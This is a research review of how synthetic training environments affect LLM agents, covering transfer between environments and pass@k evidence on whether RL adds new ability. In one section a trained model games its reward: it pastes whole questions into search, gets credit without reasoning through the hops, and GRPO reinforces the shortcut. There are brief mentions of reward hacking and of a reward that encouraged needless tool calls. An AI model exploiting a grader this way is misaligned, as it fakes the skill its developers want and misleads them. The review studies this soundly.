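All 24 scores rose, although the training worlds contained no facts about the real one. Some of the rise may only reflect practice with the search tool, especially for Llama, which started very low. But the Qwen models also learned to search roughly in proportion to the number of hops in a question, which is harder to explain as practice with the tool. Llama's searches increased with difficulty and then levelled off, while Phi's showed no such pattern. The models scored about as well in a newly generated world of the same size, so they hadn't just memorised the family trees.

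Searching was easier in these tests than it would be on the open web, because each benchmark had its own small collection of documents, built from the relevant passages and some distractors. When Kabra and colleagues pooled all six collections, the average score of the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen fell only from 48.4 to 46.5, but Llama's fell from 35.1 to 29.9.

### How real training data compared

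As a control, Kabra and colleagues trained the models on 55,000 questions drawn at random from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two collections that people wrote or annotated, and let them search the 2018 Wikipedia. On the three older benchmarks, which use the same Wikipedia, all four models did better after training on real data than on fictional data. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 56.7 after real training and 52.2 after fictional training, up from 30.8 before training. For that model, fictional training produced more than four-fifths of the gain from real training.

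On the three newer benchmarks the order reversed for both Qwen models, while Llama and Phi still did better with real data, though by less. The breakdown for one training run of the smaller Qwen shows where the reversal came from:

| Test | After fictional training | After real training |
|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds-RM (real names) | 35.9 | 37.6 |
| SynthWorlds-SM (invented names) | 34.8 | 25.1 |
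| FRAMES (real articles) | 27.6 | 21.3 |

The difference is largest on the test with invented names, which the fictional training data also uses. With real names, the model trained on real data was slightly ahead, though within the margin of error. FRAMES is therefore the only one of the three tests where fictional training gave better results on real facts. HotpotQA questions need two hops, the fictional ones up to seven and FRAMES up to 15, so the advantage on FRAMES may come from training on questions with more hops rather than on invented facts. A control trained on seven-hop questions about real people would separate the two explanations.

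The paired SynthWorlds tests also measure how much a model benefits from facts it already knows. Its "knowledge advantage" is its score with real names minus its score with invented names. For the smaller Qwen, this was 8 points before training, 11 after training on real data and 0 after training on fictional data. Kabra and colleagues explain that real questions reward a model for recalling a fact from pre-training instead of looking it up, which fictional questions never do. The model hadn't forgotten its facts, since its score on a separate recall test stayed at about 14%. But based on the scores in the first table, fictional training shrank Llama's advantage only from about 5 points to 4, and Phi's grew from 7 to about 8.

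### A shortcut that the exact grader rewarded

Kabra and colleagues also varied the training questions for the smaller Qwen and Llama models. When they replaced half of the questions with comparisons ("Who is older, the friend of Alice's parent or Bob's sister?"), the models improved on comparison questions in the real tests, but most of the transfer came from questions that were plain chains of hops.

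Adding up to three constraints to the questions made transfer worse. One example is "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" A rare occupation or an exact birth date identifies very few people, so the model could paste the entire question into the search tool and often get the right article at once. It then received full reward without working through the chain of relations, and GRPO reinforced this shortcut.

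Most real questions contain no such giveaway. One MuSiQue question asks which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The model trained with constraints searched for the full question, tried five near-copies of it, and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", a song by that performer. The model trained on plain hops first identified the performer as Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him, and answered "Hey Jude".

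The flaw here was in the combination of questions and search tool, which let the model answer correctly without using the skill the questions were meant to teach. The answers the grader rewarded in training were correct, so a builder who checked only the grader or only the training reward would have missed the flaw.

### Copies of live websites

*PhantomEnvironments* tests a general skill on unfamiliar material. A developer who buys a clone of a particular website has the narrower goal of improving a model's performance on that site. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested this by copying four sites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub) and evaluating the trained model on the live originals.

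To clone a site, people record themselves using it. A coding agent turns the recordings into a working clone with its own pages, server and database, which people review, typically over three to five rounds. GPT-5.4 then attempts tasks in the clone, and automatic checks keep only the solutions that are correct and efficient and in which the model asks the user's permission where it should.

The smaller model learns by imitating these recorded solutions, which is supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so the experiment gives only limited evidence about RL environments. The model isn't searching for whatever scores best in the simulator, so simulation optimisation bias has less opportunity to develop.

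Awadallah and colleagues started from the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The baseline model trained on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, just enough to operate the browser. The other model trained on the solutions from the four clones as well. Success on the live sites rose as follows:

| Live site | Baseline | With training in the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
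| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The live sites had advertisements, delays and layouts that the copies lacked, so at least some of what the model learned carried over despite those differences. But the baseline also had less training data, so extra demonstrations on any websites might have produced part of the 10-point gain. Training on an equal number of demonstrations from unrelated sites would have shown how much. The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with about 150 tasks, which would make the gain about 15 additional successes. The uncertainty is then roughly 9 points either way if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

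The finished 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 model scores 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, a test on 136 popular live sites, while its predecessor, Fara-7B, scored 34.1%. This improvement cannot be attributed to the synthetic environments alone, because solutions from them made up only 12.8% of the training data, and the underlying model and the teacher changed at the same time.

### A thousand generated applications

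Hand-reviewed copies are slow to make. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a system that automates the work. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 invents 1,000 applications, from shops to travel services. For each application it writes ten tasks, then a database that makes the tasks possible, then tools for reading and changing the database, and then code that compares the database before and after an attempt. If any code fails to run, the system returns the error to GPT-5, which writes the code again. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. The model calls cost about $57 per hundred environments, a tiny fraction of the price of one commercial website replica.

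Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models on 526 of these environments. GPT-5 graded each attempt from its record and the output of the checking code. They tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, τ²-bench and MCP-Universe. τ²-bench simulates customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, and MCP-Universe connects models to working services such as maps and financial data.

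| Test | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.2 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine overall scores rose, but most of the improvement on the Berkeley test came from simple requests. When Wang and colleagues grouped the test's tasks by how many tool calls they required, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the simplest group, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on the hardest. Its score for recognising that no available tool fits a request fell from 76.4 to 70.8, probably because the reward always encouraged a tool call. On MCP-Universe, the test with the most realistic services, the same model completed eight or nine more of the roughly 180 tasks.

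The study has no control trained on real applications, but it does compare the coded environments with a setup in which GPT-5 generated each tool's response and the tasks and tools stayed the same. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with GPT-5's responses scored 52.5 on the Berkeley test, slightly below its starting point, so practice with the tool format can't explain its 12-point gain in the coded environments. The evidence is weaker for the largest model, which reached 67.7 with GPT-5's responses and 70.2 with the coded environments.

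The variety of environments mattered a great deal. The 4-billion-parameter model became much worse after training in only ten environments, improved with 100, and improved further with 526. The training method mattered just as much. Wang and colleagues normally show the model only the last few steps of its history, during both training and testing. When they showed the 4-billion-parameter model its full history in both, it scored 55.4 on the Berkeley test and 15.9 on τ²-bench, almost the same as with no training. A developer who tried only the full-history version would have concluded that training in these same environments did not help.

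The gains occurred despite flaws in the environments. Two language models reviewed a sample of 100 environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and judged that the bugs blocked 14% of the tasks, while the other reported 83% and 11.5%. Results from a rival collection, EnvScaler, suggest that relying on one outside test is risky. Training on EnvScaler raised the 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench score to 39.4, higher than Agent World Model did, but lowered its Berkeley score from 53.8 to 36.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existing tasks used to build EnvScaler may overlap with τ²-bench.

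CodeGym's training tasks are less like the eventual test. Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, turned programming-contest problems into about 13,000 tool-use environments. One problem asks for the number closest to a target in a sorted list. The model solves it by calling tools rather than writing a program. One tool returns the target and the length of the list, another returns the number at a chosen position, and a third submits the answer. The model has to choose which positions to look up, as a program would. The tasks take 44 tool calls on average.

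After reinforcement learning in these environments, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved by 8.7 points on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-bench. The environments' subject matter has nothing in common with customer service, so the gain probably comes from learning to call tools in a sensible order and use what they return.

### Worlds played by a language model

GPT-5 worked poorly as a simulated environment for two of Wang and colleagues' three models, but two other groups got better results using language models as simulators. Both groups also trained models in the software that their simulators imitated, which provides a rough control.

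In DreamGym, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model simulates the software that agents are trained to use. Chen and colleagues compared training in this simulator with training on 80,000 steps in the original software. They used three agent models and two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and the older PPO, which gives six comparisons on each of three benchmarks. DreamGym also has a theoretical guarantee, but it is too weak to be of practical use.

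On WebShop, an artificial online shop, training in the simulator did better in two of the six comparisons but scored 1.7 points lower on average. On ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks in a simulated home, it did worse in all six, by an average of 5.6 points. On WebArena-Lite, which contains working copies of websites, it did better in all six, with success rates of 9.1% to 14.5%, compared with 4.8% to 7.3% for training in the original software. Chen and colleagues write that success there exceeded 30%, but their results table does not support this. The original WebArena software is also a weak control because it is slow and hard to reset, and reinforcement learning in it barely worked.

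The results table lists zero real data for the simulated training, but that figure covers only the agent. The simulator was trained on recorded runs from the same benchmarks. After training on 10,000 recorded steps, it was already good enough to train an agent to over 50% success on WebShop.

Training in the simulator and then briefly in the original software did better than either method alone in most cases. On WebShop and ALFWorld, agents that took 5,000 steps in the original software after simulator training beat agents trained only in the original software for 80,000 steps in nine of the 12 comparisons. This is the more useful finding for a developer whose real system is expensive to run, because the short real phase can correct habits that only worked in the simulator.

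*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a system from Microsoft and two universities that combines imitation with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini first wrote imaginary work sessions, including the user's requests, the agent's actions and the software's replies. For OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, 76 recorded sessions served as examples for 30,000 imaginary ones. A model learned to imitate these, then went through reinforcement learning in which o4-mini simulated the office software and judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

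| Qwen2.5-7B on OfficeBench | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| After imitation | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After imitation and RL in the simulated software | 64.7% | 34.5% |
| After imitation and RL in the benchmark's software | 60.8% | 28.6% |

Imitation produced about three-quarters of the total improvement. Its share was larger on τ²-bench, where imitation raised the same model's score from 14.7 to 40.1 and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 42.8.

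Training with the simulated software also appears to have worked better than training with the original, which Li, Inan and colleagues attribute to its error messages. The benchmark's software returned a fixed failure notice, while o4-mini's messages gave a reason, such as a proposed meeting overlapping with a lunch break, which helped the model being trained fix its mistake. This explanation is plausible, but judging by the percentages, each column covers only about 50 tasks, so the simulator's lead is two or three tasks. A model trained with such explanations may also do worse with software that gives none, although the OfficeBench scores show no sign of this.

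### Comparing the gains

| Study | Training environment and method | Model size | Distance from training to test | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | Rule-generated fictional people; RL | 3–7 billion | Same skill, unrelated facts | 22.1 → 42.1, average of six tests (Qwen 3B) | Untrained model; equal amount of real data |
| Awadallah and colleagues | Copies of four websites; imitation | 9 billion | The same four sites, live | 73.4% → 83.4% | Model with less training, on other sites |
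| Wang and colleagues | 526 generated applications; RL | 4–14 billion | New tools and tasks | 2 to 12 points on most tests | Untrained model; GPT-5 as environment; no real data |
| Du and colleagues | Programming problems as tool use; RL | 32 billion | Unrelated subject matter | 8.7 points | Untrained model |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model imitating a benchmark; RL | 3–8 billion | The benchmark it imitates | From 9 points behind the control to 8 ahead | Training in the benchmark itself |
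| Li, Inan and colleagues | Language model imitating office software; imitation, then RL | 7 billion | Same software, more applications per task | 19.2% → 49.6%, average on OfficeBench | Untrained model; RL in the benchmark itself |

The gains can't be ranked because the tests and starting points differ. A ten-point gain on the four websites copied for training is good evidence that the copies were faithful, but little evidence of how the model would do on a fifth site. CodeGym's smaller gain is better evidence of a general skill, since nothing in its training resembled the customers in its test.

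"Real" also means different things in these studies. The live websites and the working services in MCP-Universe are real systems, and *PhantomEnvironments* uses real encyclopaedia text. WebShop, ALFWorld, OfficeBench and τ²-bench are themselves synthetic, so success in them shows that a model can transfer what it learned from one synthetic environment to another. All the tests consist of prepared tasks, most of which take minutes and have a definite correct result. None measures whether a model can sustain a week-long project or notice that the assignment is mistaken.

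Most of these small models also had help from a much stronger one. GPT-5.4 supplied the demonstrations for Fara-1.5, GPT-5 built and graded the applications in Agent World Model, and o4-mini simulated Simia's office and judged the work done in it. Part of each gain may therefore be knowledge passed down from the stronger model. A developer training the strongest model available could not obtain knowledge this way. *PhantomEnvironments* avoids this problem by using only rules to produce its worlds and rewards. But its largest model has 7 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment, with its real-data control, on a frontier model.

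## Experiments that train in one environment and test in others

A test on one benchmark can miss losses on others, as the mixed results from Agent World Model showed. To look for such losses, researchers train several copies of a model, each in a different environment, and test every copy in all the environments. They record the results in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment. Each cell contains the score after training minus the score before. The diagonal cells give the gain in the training environment, and the other cells give the transfer, which is negative if training made the model worse there.

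Two studies from early 2026 filled in such matrices for small models. Between them they used seven environments:

- WebShop, an artificial online shop where the model searches and clicks to find a product that fits a description
- SearchQA, a set of questions to answer with a search engine
- TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items from ingredients
- ALFWorld, a simulated home with chores such as cleaning an object and putting it away
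- BabyAI, a grid of rooms where the model follows instructions such as "go to the yellow ball"
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with longer tasks and more possible actions than ALFWorld

All seven are artificial, so the matrices measure transfer between simulations only.

### Gains and losses across five environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in every environment on the list except Sokoban and SciWorld.

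Xi and colleagues first tested transfer within a single environment. They labelled each task easy or hard according to how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on it, then trained on one kind and tested on both. On WebShop, training on easy tasks alone raised that model's score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks. On SearchQA, training on easy tasks raised the hard-task score from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 after training on hard tasks. Part of the WebShop gain probably comes from learning how to use the shop's pages and commands, which easy and hard tasks share. They recommend training on easy tasks first and hard ones second, although this order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

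Transfer between environments was much weaker. The table gives the changes for the 7-billion-parameter model, in points out of 100:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
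| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

When the 7-billion-parameter model was tested in environments it hadn't trained in, its score rose in 15 of 20 cases, and the smaller model's rose in 13 of 20. But the larger model gained only 3.4 points on average in these tests, compared with 41.5 in the environments where it had trained. About three-fifths of the 3.4 came from tests on BabyAI, while average scores on SearchQA and ALFWorld fell slightly. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so a model that is new to it gets little help in correcting its mistakes.

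One of the larger gains, in WebShop after training in SearchQA, has a fairly clear cause. In the example Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into WebShop's search bar, much like the shortcut that some questions in *PhantomEnvironments* rewarded. After training in SearchQA, the model searched for the important details and picked them out of the results. Training in WebShop helped much less in SearchQA, where the score rose by 2.1 points. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found similarly lopsided transfer among six social environments, where training on a calendar task greatly reduced performance in bargaining and job interviews.

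The largest drop in the matrix is on WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. Of the five environments, only BabyAI gives the model a list of valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to depend on this list, became worse at reasoning over long tasks, and then failed to produce valid actions in environments without one.

Their other results don't fit this explanation well. TextCraft and ALFWorld provide no list either, yet the same model improved slightly on both. After the same BabyAI training, the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 15.30 to 28.36 on WebShop but fell from 13.19 to 4.50 on ALFWorld. Dependence on the list may still be part of the cause, and retraining in a version of BabyAI without the list would test this directly. Repeated training runs would also help, because Xi and colleagues averaged eight attempts per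 task but reported no variation between runs.

*Gym-V* (2026) built similar matrices for visual tasks and games. Its more general explanation of negative transfer is that training can teach a default strategy that works in one environment but is wrong in another. Transfer was also sparser and more fragile between its multi-turn games than between its single-turn tasks.

### Adding a second environment

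Xi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model kept most of what it had learned in the first environment, losing 2 points there on average and 9 at worst. In 15 of the 20 pairs, it scored lower in the second environment than a model trained only there, once by 13 points, although Xi and colleagues write that it did as well or better.

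These runs also show whether training in a second environment prevents losses in environments the model never trains in. Each run leaves out three environments, which gives 60 results. The average gain over the untrained model was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in a single environment, but a third of the results were losses, up from a quarter. Training in BabyAI often still lowered WebShop scores. For example, the model scored 38.30 on WebShop after training in TextCraft, but 23.00 after training in TextCraft and then BabyAI.

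Xi and colleagues trained another model on a mixture of all five environments, and it did well in all five. Because the training had included every environment, there was no new one to test the model in.

### A study in which transfer was mostly negative

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got worse results in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld, repeating each run with three random seeds. The original model almost always failed in WebShop and SciWorld, so they prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other had supervised training on recorded sessions from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a step they compare to mid-training.

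Success rates fell in 16 of the 18 off-diagonal cells. For the starting model with supervised training, they fell in all 12:

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per rollout | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | **+20.2** |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −1.9 | −4.3 | **+35.7** | −5.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.9 | **+28.7** | −5.1 | −4.2 |
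| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | **+60.6** | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |

The starting models explain part of the contrast with Qwen. They had recently been trained in some of the test environments, so they had newly learned skills that further training could erode. Training in WebShop had raised one model's success rate there from almost zero to 34.4%, and further training in ALFWorld or Sokoban cut it to about 15%. The base model may also matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on the same mathematics data and found that their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

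Liu, Guan and colleagues then looked for properties of a training environment that were associated with smaller losses. They measured the richness of its state information by the average number of characters the model sees, and its planning complexity by the average number of steps in a rollout, counting each failed rollout as 50 steps. Training in SciWorld or Sokoban, which have fairly rich states and require long rollouts, caused the smallest losses. Realism didn't seem to help. SciWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's, but training in ALFWorld lowered success in SciWorld by 8 points, while training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles lowered it by 5.

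With only four environments, other properties could fit the pattern just as well. The planning measure depends heavily on how often the starting model failed, and the four environments rank in the same order on both. Losses elsewhere also grew with the gain in training, as ALFWorld had by far the largest gain and caused the largest losses. To check whether the size of the gain explained the losses, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere rose from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still below ALFWorld's 6.7.

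### Adding irrelevant text

They also changed one of the two properties deliberately. In about half the training rollouts, they added irrelevant details to what the model saw, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

This produced 15 comparisons across the two starting models and three training environments. With the extra text, the average loss in untrained environments shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0, and 11 of the 15 scores improved. There was almost no positive transfer, since only one score ended above its level before training. That score was for ALFWorld after training in WebShop, where the extra text raised success from 17.0% to 25.8%, one of the larger improvements.

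Liu, Guan and colleagues take this as causal evidence that richer states help. But the added text also varied between rollouts, so the benefit may have come from variety, as in domain randomisation, rather than from the amount of information. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would distinguish between these explanations. They left planning complexity unchanged because altering it would alter the tasks, so the evidence for its effect is still only correlational.

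*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related method that a developer used to train its own model. The developer added several kinds of environmental noise during training and made the noise more complex over time. It reports that this substantially improved the model's performance under imperfect conditions.

### Supervised preparation and written reasoning

Supervised training before reinforcement learning helped a model keep its skill in the environments that the supervised training covered. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, success on WebShop fell from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model that had this supervised training, and from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model that did not. The WebShop sessions used in the supervised training were the model's own unfiltered attempts, so familiarity with the shop may have been enough to preserve the skill.

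The effect reversed on Sokoban, which was not part of the preparation. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, the prepared model's success rate on Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model's stayed at about 12.5%. Choosing mid-training data to protect known uses may therefore make a model more likely to get worse at others.

Step-by-step reasoning also reduced the losses in most cases. After training in ALFWorld, the supervised starting model succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without. This problem would not have been visible in the training score. When trained in Sokoban, the same starting model gained 60.7 points there without reasoning and 35.7 with it, yet the version without reasoning did worse in all three other environments. But the models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so part of the difference may come from how they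 worked at test time rather than what they had learned.

### Hundreds of environments

Adding a second environment had little effect in Xi and colleagues' experiment, but developers now produce hundreds of environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, notes that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean different things, including adding tasks under the same rules and adding worlds with different rules. Only the second exposes a model to new kinds of action and response.

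*RLVE* (2025) varied the number of environments while keeping the training set-up the same. It trained four models in collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 automatically graded environments, each containing the smaller ones, and tested them in 50 environments held out from training. Larger collections led to higher scores for all four models. Testing in held-out environments gives stronger evidence of a general benefit than testing a mixture only on its own components, although environments from one project may share conventions that a model can learn.

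Gains on outside benchmarks have been smaller. In *ToolVerse* (2026), going from 100 to 422 training environments raised the score on the Berkeley function-calling test from 35.0 to 37.5. The score on τ²-bench rose from 27.6 with 200 environments to 32.1 with 300, but only to 32.4 with all 422.

The kinds of training problems may matter as much as their number. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 20,000 synthetic problems of four types, including predicting a program's output and finding inputs that make it fail. The model did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems, and it was more likely to solve a coding problem at least once in ten attempts. But the two sets of problems differed in both source and variety, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

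A model can also overfit to its harness, the software that gives it tools and runs it. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats variety in harnesses as a separate dimension from variety in tasks and environments. A possible example of this overfitting is in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which reports that the model solved 60.5% of a set of real GitHub issues in one harness and 53.7% in another, even though its training had imitated the tools of several harnesses. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training the model's successor with varied harnesses to reduce this overfitting.

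### Larger models

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports one of the more informative comparisons on a large model. It describes 1,827 generated environments, including a trip-planning task with its own database and tools. Reinforcement learning in these environments alone substantially raised scores on τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, another test that connects models to software services. A related model trained with reinforcement learning only on code and search showed no such improvement, although it trained with real coding tools and a real search engine. Training in the synthetic environments probably transferred better because they, like the tests, require the model to work with an unfamiliar set of functions. The comparison is only a rough control because the two models also differed in other ways.

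Xiaomi reports broader transfer from code in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), where large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved performance on other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two developers used different models and mostly different tests, so their reports don't establish how much training on code improves performance on other tasks.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found wide transfer in a different skill, predicting how an environment will respond. A 35-billion-parameter model learned to predict what a computer terminal would return after each command. In 100 training steps, its score on terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores at predicting the responses of coding environments, search engines and other tools rose by 5 to 12 points. Better predictions could help a model act in these environments, but the experiment didn't test whether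 they do.

For NVIDIA, the main benefit of training in varied environments is that it keeps the model from getting worse at other tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training in 21 environments at once gave stable gains, while training in a single one caused "severe regressions" on other benchmarks, but it gives no figures for this comparison. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) says that simultaneous training was less prone to reward hacking than training in stages.

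The 21 environments cover mathematics, code, safety, chat, instruction following, long documents and tool use, which are largely the areas that NVIDIA's benchmarks test. The mixture may have prevented losses by training every skill that NVIDIA measured. That is useful to a developer who knows what customers will ask for, but it doesn't show that a varied mixture protects skills outside it. *RLVE*'s results suggest that variety also helps in new environments of a similar kind. None of these studies shows that variety removes losses in less similar environments, and the supervised preparation in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* made a skill it didn't cover more fragile. A stronger study would train models on mixtures of increasing size, test each model in the same set of very different environments, and report the worst loss as well as the average.

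### What small text games can show

Most of the full matrices come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on fairly small sets of tasks. Xi and colleagues used 444 training tasks for TextCraft and 810 for BabyAI. A frontier model trains on far more tasks, usually in a mixture, and can already phrase a search or follow a command format, so it should gain less from learning these basics.

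BabyAI training hurt one Qwen model on WebShop and helped another from the same family, so even the direction of transfer is hard to extrapolate from one model to another. The 18-point loss is a poor guide to how much any frontier model would lose.

Small games are more useful for finding mechanisms, because researchers can readily remove a list of valid actions, add irrelevant text or turn off reasoning, and then train again. NVIDIA's regressions suggest that losses from narrow training also occur in much larger models, since the company compares Nemotron 3 Super with competing models of about 120 billion parameters. To measure the losses at that scale, a developer could leave one family of environments out of the mixture at a time and test the model on that family, but would have to repeat an expensive stage of training for each one.

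## Comparisons of models before and after training: new ability or more reliable use of old ability

The transfer studies report average scores, which can rise because a model now solves a problem nine times in ten instead of once in ten, or because it solves one it could not solve before. To tell these apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

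If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of them 10% of the time. The trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. The averages over both problems are:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@7 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.999 |
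| Trained model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model is more than four times as successful as the base model. The base model does better from the seventh attempt, and after 64 attempts it has almost certainly solved both problems, while the trained model has still solved only one.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate

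pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n, without putting any back, are all failures. The obvious shortcut is to put the observed success rate c/n into the first formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that this consistently underestimates pass@k. With one success in four attempts and k = 2, the shortcut gives 0.44 and the unbiased formula gives 0.50.

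### The case that training makes existing solutions more likely

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossing curves like these in many models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama to versions that other developers had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On one of these, Minerva, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Models trained on code and on visual mathematics showed the same pattern.

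When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell as training went on. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

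"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning shifts probability towards solutions the base model already produces, so the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

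Which problems a model can solve depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a correct solution to almost any problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their base models succeed within realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. A "new ability" must therefore mean success within some practical number of attempts. If training raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in ten, saying that the base model could already solve the problem tells us little.

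### Whether the curves really cross

All the points on a pass@k curve come from the same set of attempts, so unlucky results on a few problems can distort the whole curve. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore asks for statistical evidence that the trained model is ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Yang retested four of Yue and colleagues' model pairs on a different set of 1,000 problems. All four pairs of curves crossed visibly, but only the pair for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen met the criterion. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for the number of models tested.

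The limit on answer length also affects the comparison, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, a model trained from it, and their pass@k curves didn't cross. At 16,000 tokens the curves appeared to cross, but the crossing was statistically supported only at 32,000. In a more extreme case, a small Qwen base model failed to finish 78% of its attempts. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 26 points higher at pass@1, and much of that gain may have come from learning to end its answers.

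Some researchers reply to Yue and colleagues that the earlier training runs were too short to produce new abilities. ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, is the product of deliberately prolonged reinforcement learning. Yang included it in a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem and the longest token limit. The table gives the change from the base model, in percentage points:

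| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts | Statistically supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

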